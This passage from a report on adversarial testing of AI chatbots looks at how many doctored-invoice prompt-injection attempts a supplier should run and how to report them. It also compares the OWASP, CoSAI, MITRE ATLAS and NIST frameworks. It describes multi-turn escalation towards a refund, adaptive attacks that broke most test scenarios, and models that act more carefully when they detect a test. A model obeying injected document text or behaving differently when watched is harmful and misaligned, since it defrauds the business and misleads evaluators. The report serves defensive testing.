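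The choice of files matters even when the average success rate stays the same. Suppose a supplier has 100 doctored invoices, of which one always works and the other 99 never do, so the average is 1%. It can make 300 attempts in three ways:

- It picks one file at random and uploads it 300 times. The chance of finding the weakness is 1%.
- It picks a file at random for each upload. The chance is 95%, as the formula predicts.
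- It uploads every file three times. It is certain to find the weakness.

A report that gives only "300 attempts, no successes" doesn't distinguish between these tests. The supplier also needs to state how many different attacks it used and how it chose them.

OWASP AI Exchange advises testing single-turn and multi-turn attacks separately, because a chatbot's resistance to single messages doesn't predict its resistance over a whole conversation. A bound from 300 single messages therefore doesn't apply to an attacker who starts with harmless questions about an order and works towards a refund. It also recommends testing every route by which outside text reaches the model, including uploaded documents and tool results. The supplier would need a separate count for each route.

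The model may also behave differently in the test than it does with customers. Under requirement 11.1.5 of the AISVS draft, the evaluation must assess whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, but this too applies only at Level 3. If the chatbot recognises test invoices and is more careful with them, even 10,000 clean uploads may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

An attacker who adapts causes the biggest problem, because p is then no longer fixed. A tester could have replayed AgentDojo's fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini 10,000 times without success and calculated an upper bound of 0.03%. Because that bound applies only to the attack tested, the tester would have had no warning of the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues, which broke 75% of the scenarios.

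A bigger fixed test therefore can't replace adaptive testing, but it is still useful for comparing releases if the supplier uses the same mix of attacks each time. The total number of adaptive attempts can't be used as n in the formula, because each attempt depends on what the testers learned from the previous ones. The supplier should instead report the testers' hours, their access to the filter and the number of attempts before the first success.

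### Published comparisons of the frameworks

CoSAI's paper, which its governing board approved in July 2025, compares frameworks from NIST, MITRE, OWASP and others from the perspective of people who defend AI systems. Its contributors and editors work at companies including Google, Amazon, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic. The paper doesn't discuss ETSI's standards or the ISO/IEC testing series, so it is relevant to only part of the table.

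The clearest disagreement concerns the OWASP Top 10. CoSAI credits the list with "actionable guidance" and writes that organisations can immediately address prompt injection and excessive agency, but the list is at the bottom of all three columns in the table. Both judgements can be right, because CoSAI considers how defenders can reduce a risk, while the table covers how they test the result. A developer can read the entry on excessive agency and reduce the chatbot's permissions the same day, without learning how many attacks to try afterwards.

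OWASP's own comparison matches the table more closely. In the AISVS documentation, OWASP describes the Top 10 as raising awareness of risks and AISVS as providing the detailed controls. It assigns governance to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and management systems to ISO/IEC 42001. This division makes sense, but neither the Top 10 nor AISVS specifies how much testing to do.

CoSAI also overstates the evidence behind two of the documents. It says the Top 10 distils "thousands of vulnerability reports", but according to Respan, every edition before August 2026 was based only on the community vote. It also says ATLAS documents more than 80 techniques "observed in production environments", but MITRE labels many of them as only feasible or demonstrated. A supplier who took CoSAI's description literally would give laboratory attacks the same priority as attacks that criminals have used.

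ATLAS lists mitigations, and ETSI refers readers to them under five of the 13 principles in EN 304 223. CoSAI nonetheless writes that ATLAS lacks the countermeasures that make D3FEND, MITRE's catalog of defensive techniques, valuable. CoSAI's complaint about missing playbooks is stronger, since a security team can't learn what to do during an attack from a short description of a mitigation. The disagreement has little bearing on adversarial testing, because ETSI doesn't cite the mitigations under its testing principle.

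CoSAI reaches a similar conclusion about two NIST documents that are not in the table. It finds that the risk management framework and the generative AI profile are good at identifying risks but "fall short on implementation specifics". The taxonomy also lacks specifics, as it names 23 attacks but gives no test conditions.

CoSAI is more specific about who should do the testing than most of the documents in the table. It recommends red teams that understand both security and the inner workings of machine learning, and lists tasks for them, such as prompt injection campaigns and attempts to extract a model through its public interface. It doesn't say how long a campaign should last, but it does call for standardised methods of testing robustness and shared baselines for acceptable behaviour, both of which would need an agreed amount of effort.

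ETRI calls TS 42119-2 "a key international standard for verifying the safety and reliability" of AI systems. That description fits a company that chooses demanding tests and documents them, but not the supplier that meets the minimum by accepting the risk of doctored invoices and running no adversarial tests.

CoSAI argues that the field needs convergence rather than more frameworks, because security teams lose time matching one framework's terms to another's. OWASP has started on this by expanding the links from the 2026 Top 10 to NIST and ATLAS and by offering a separate crosswalk between its guidance and established security, risk and compliance frameworks. These links save time, but they also make it easier to present one weak test as several. The supplier's brochure could list the single doctored invoice as a test for OWASP's LLM01, for indirect prompt injection in ATLAS and for NISTAML.015,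 and a buyer who didn't ask for the test record might count three tests.
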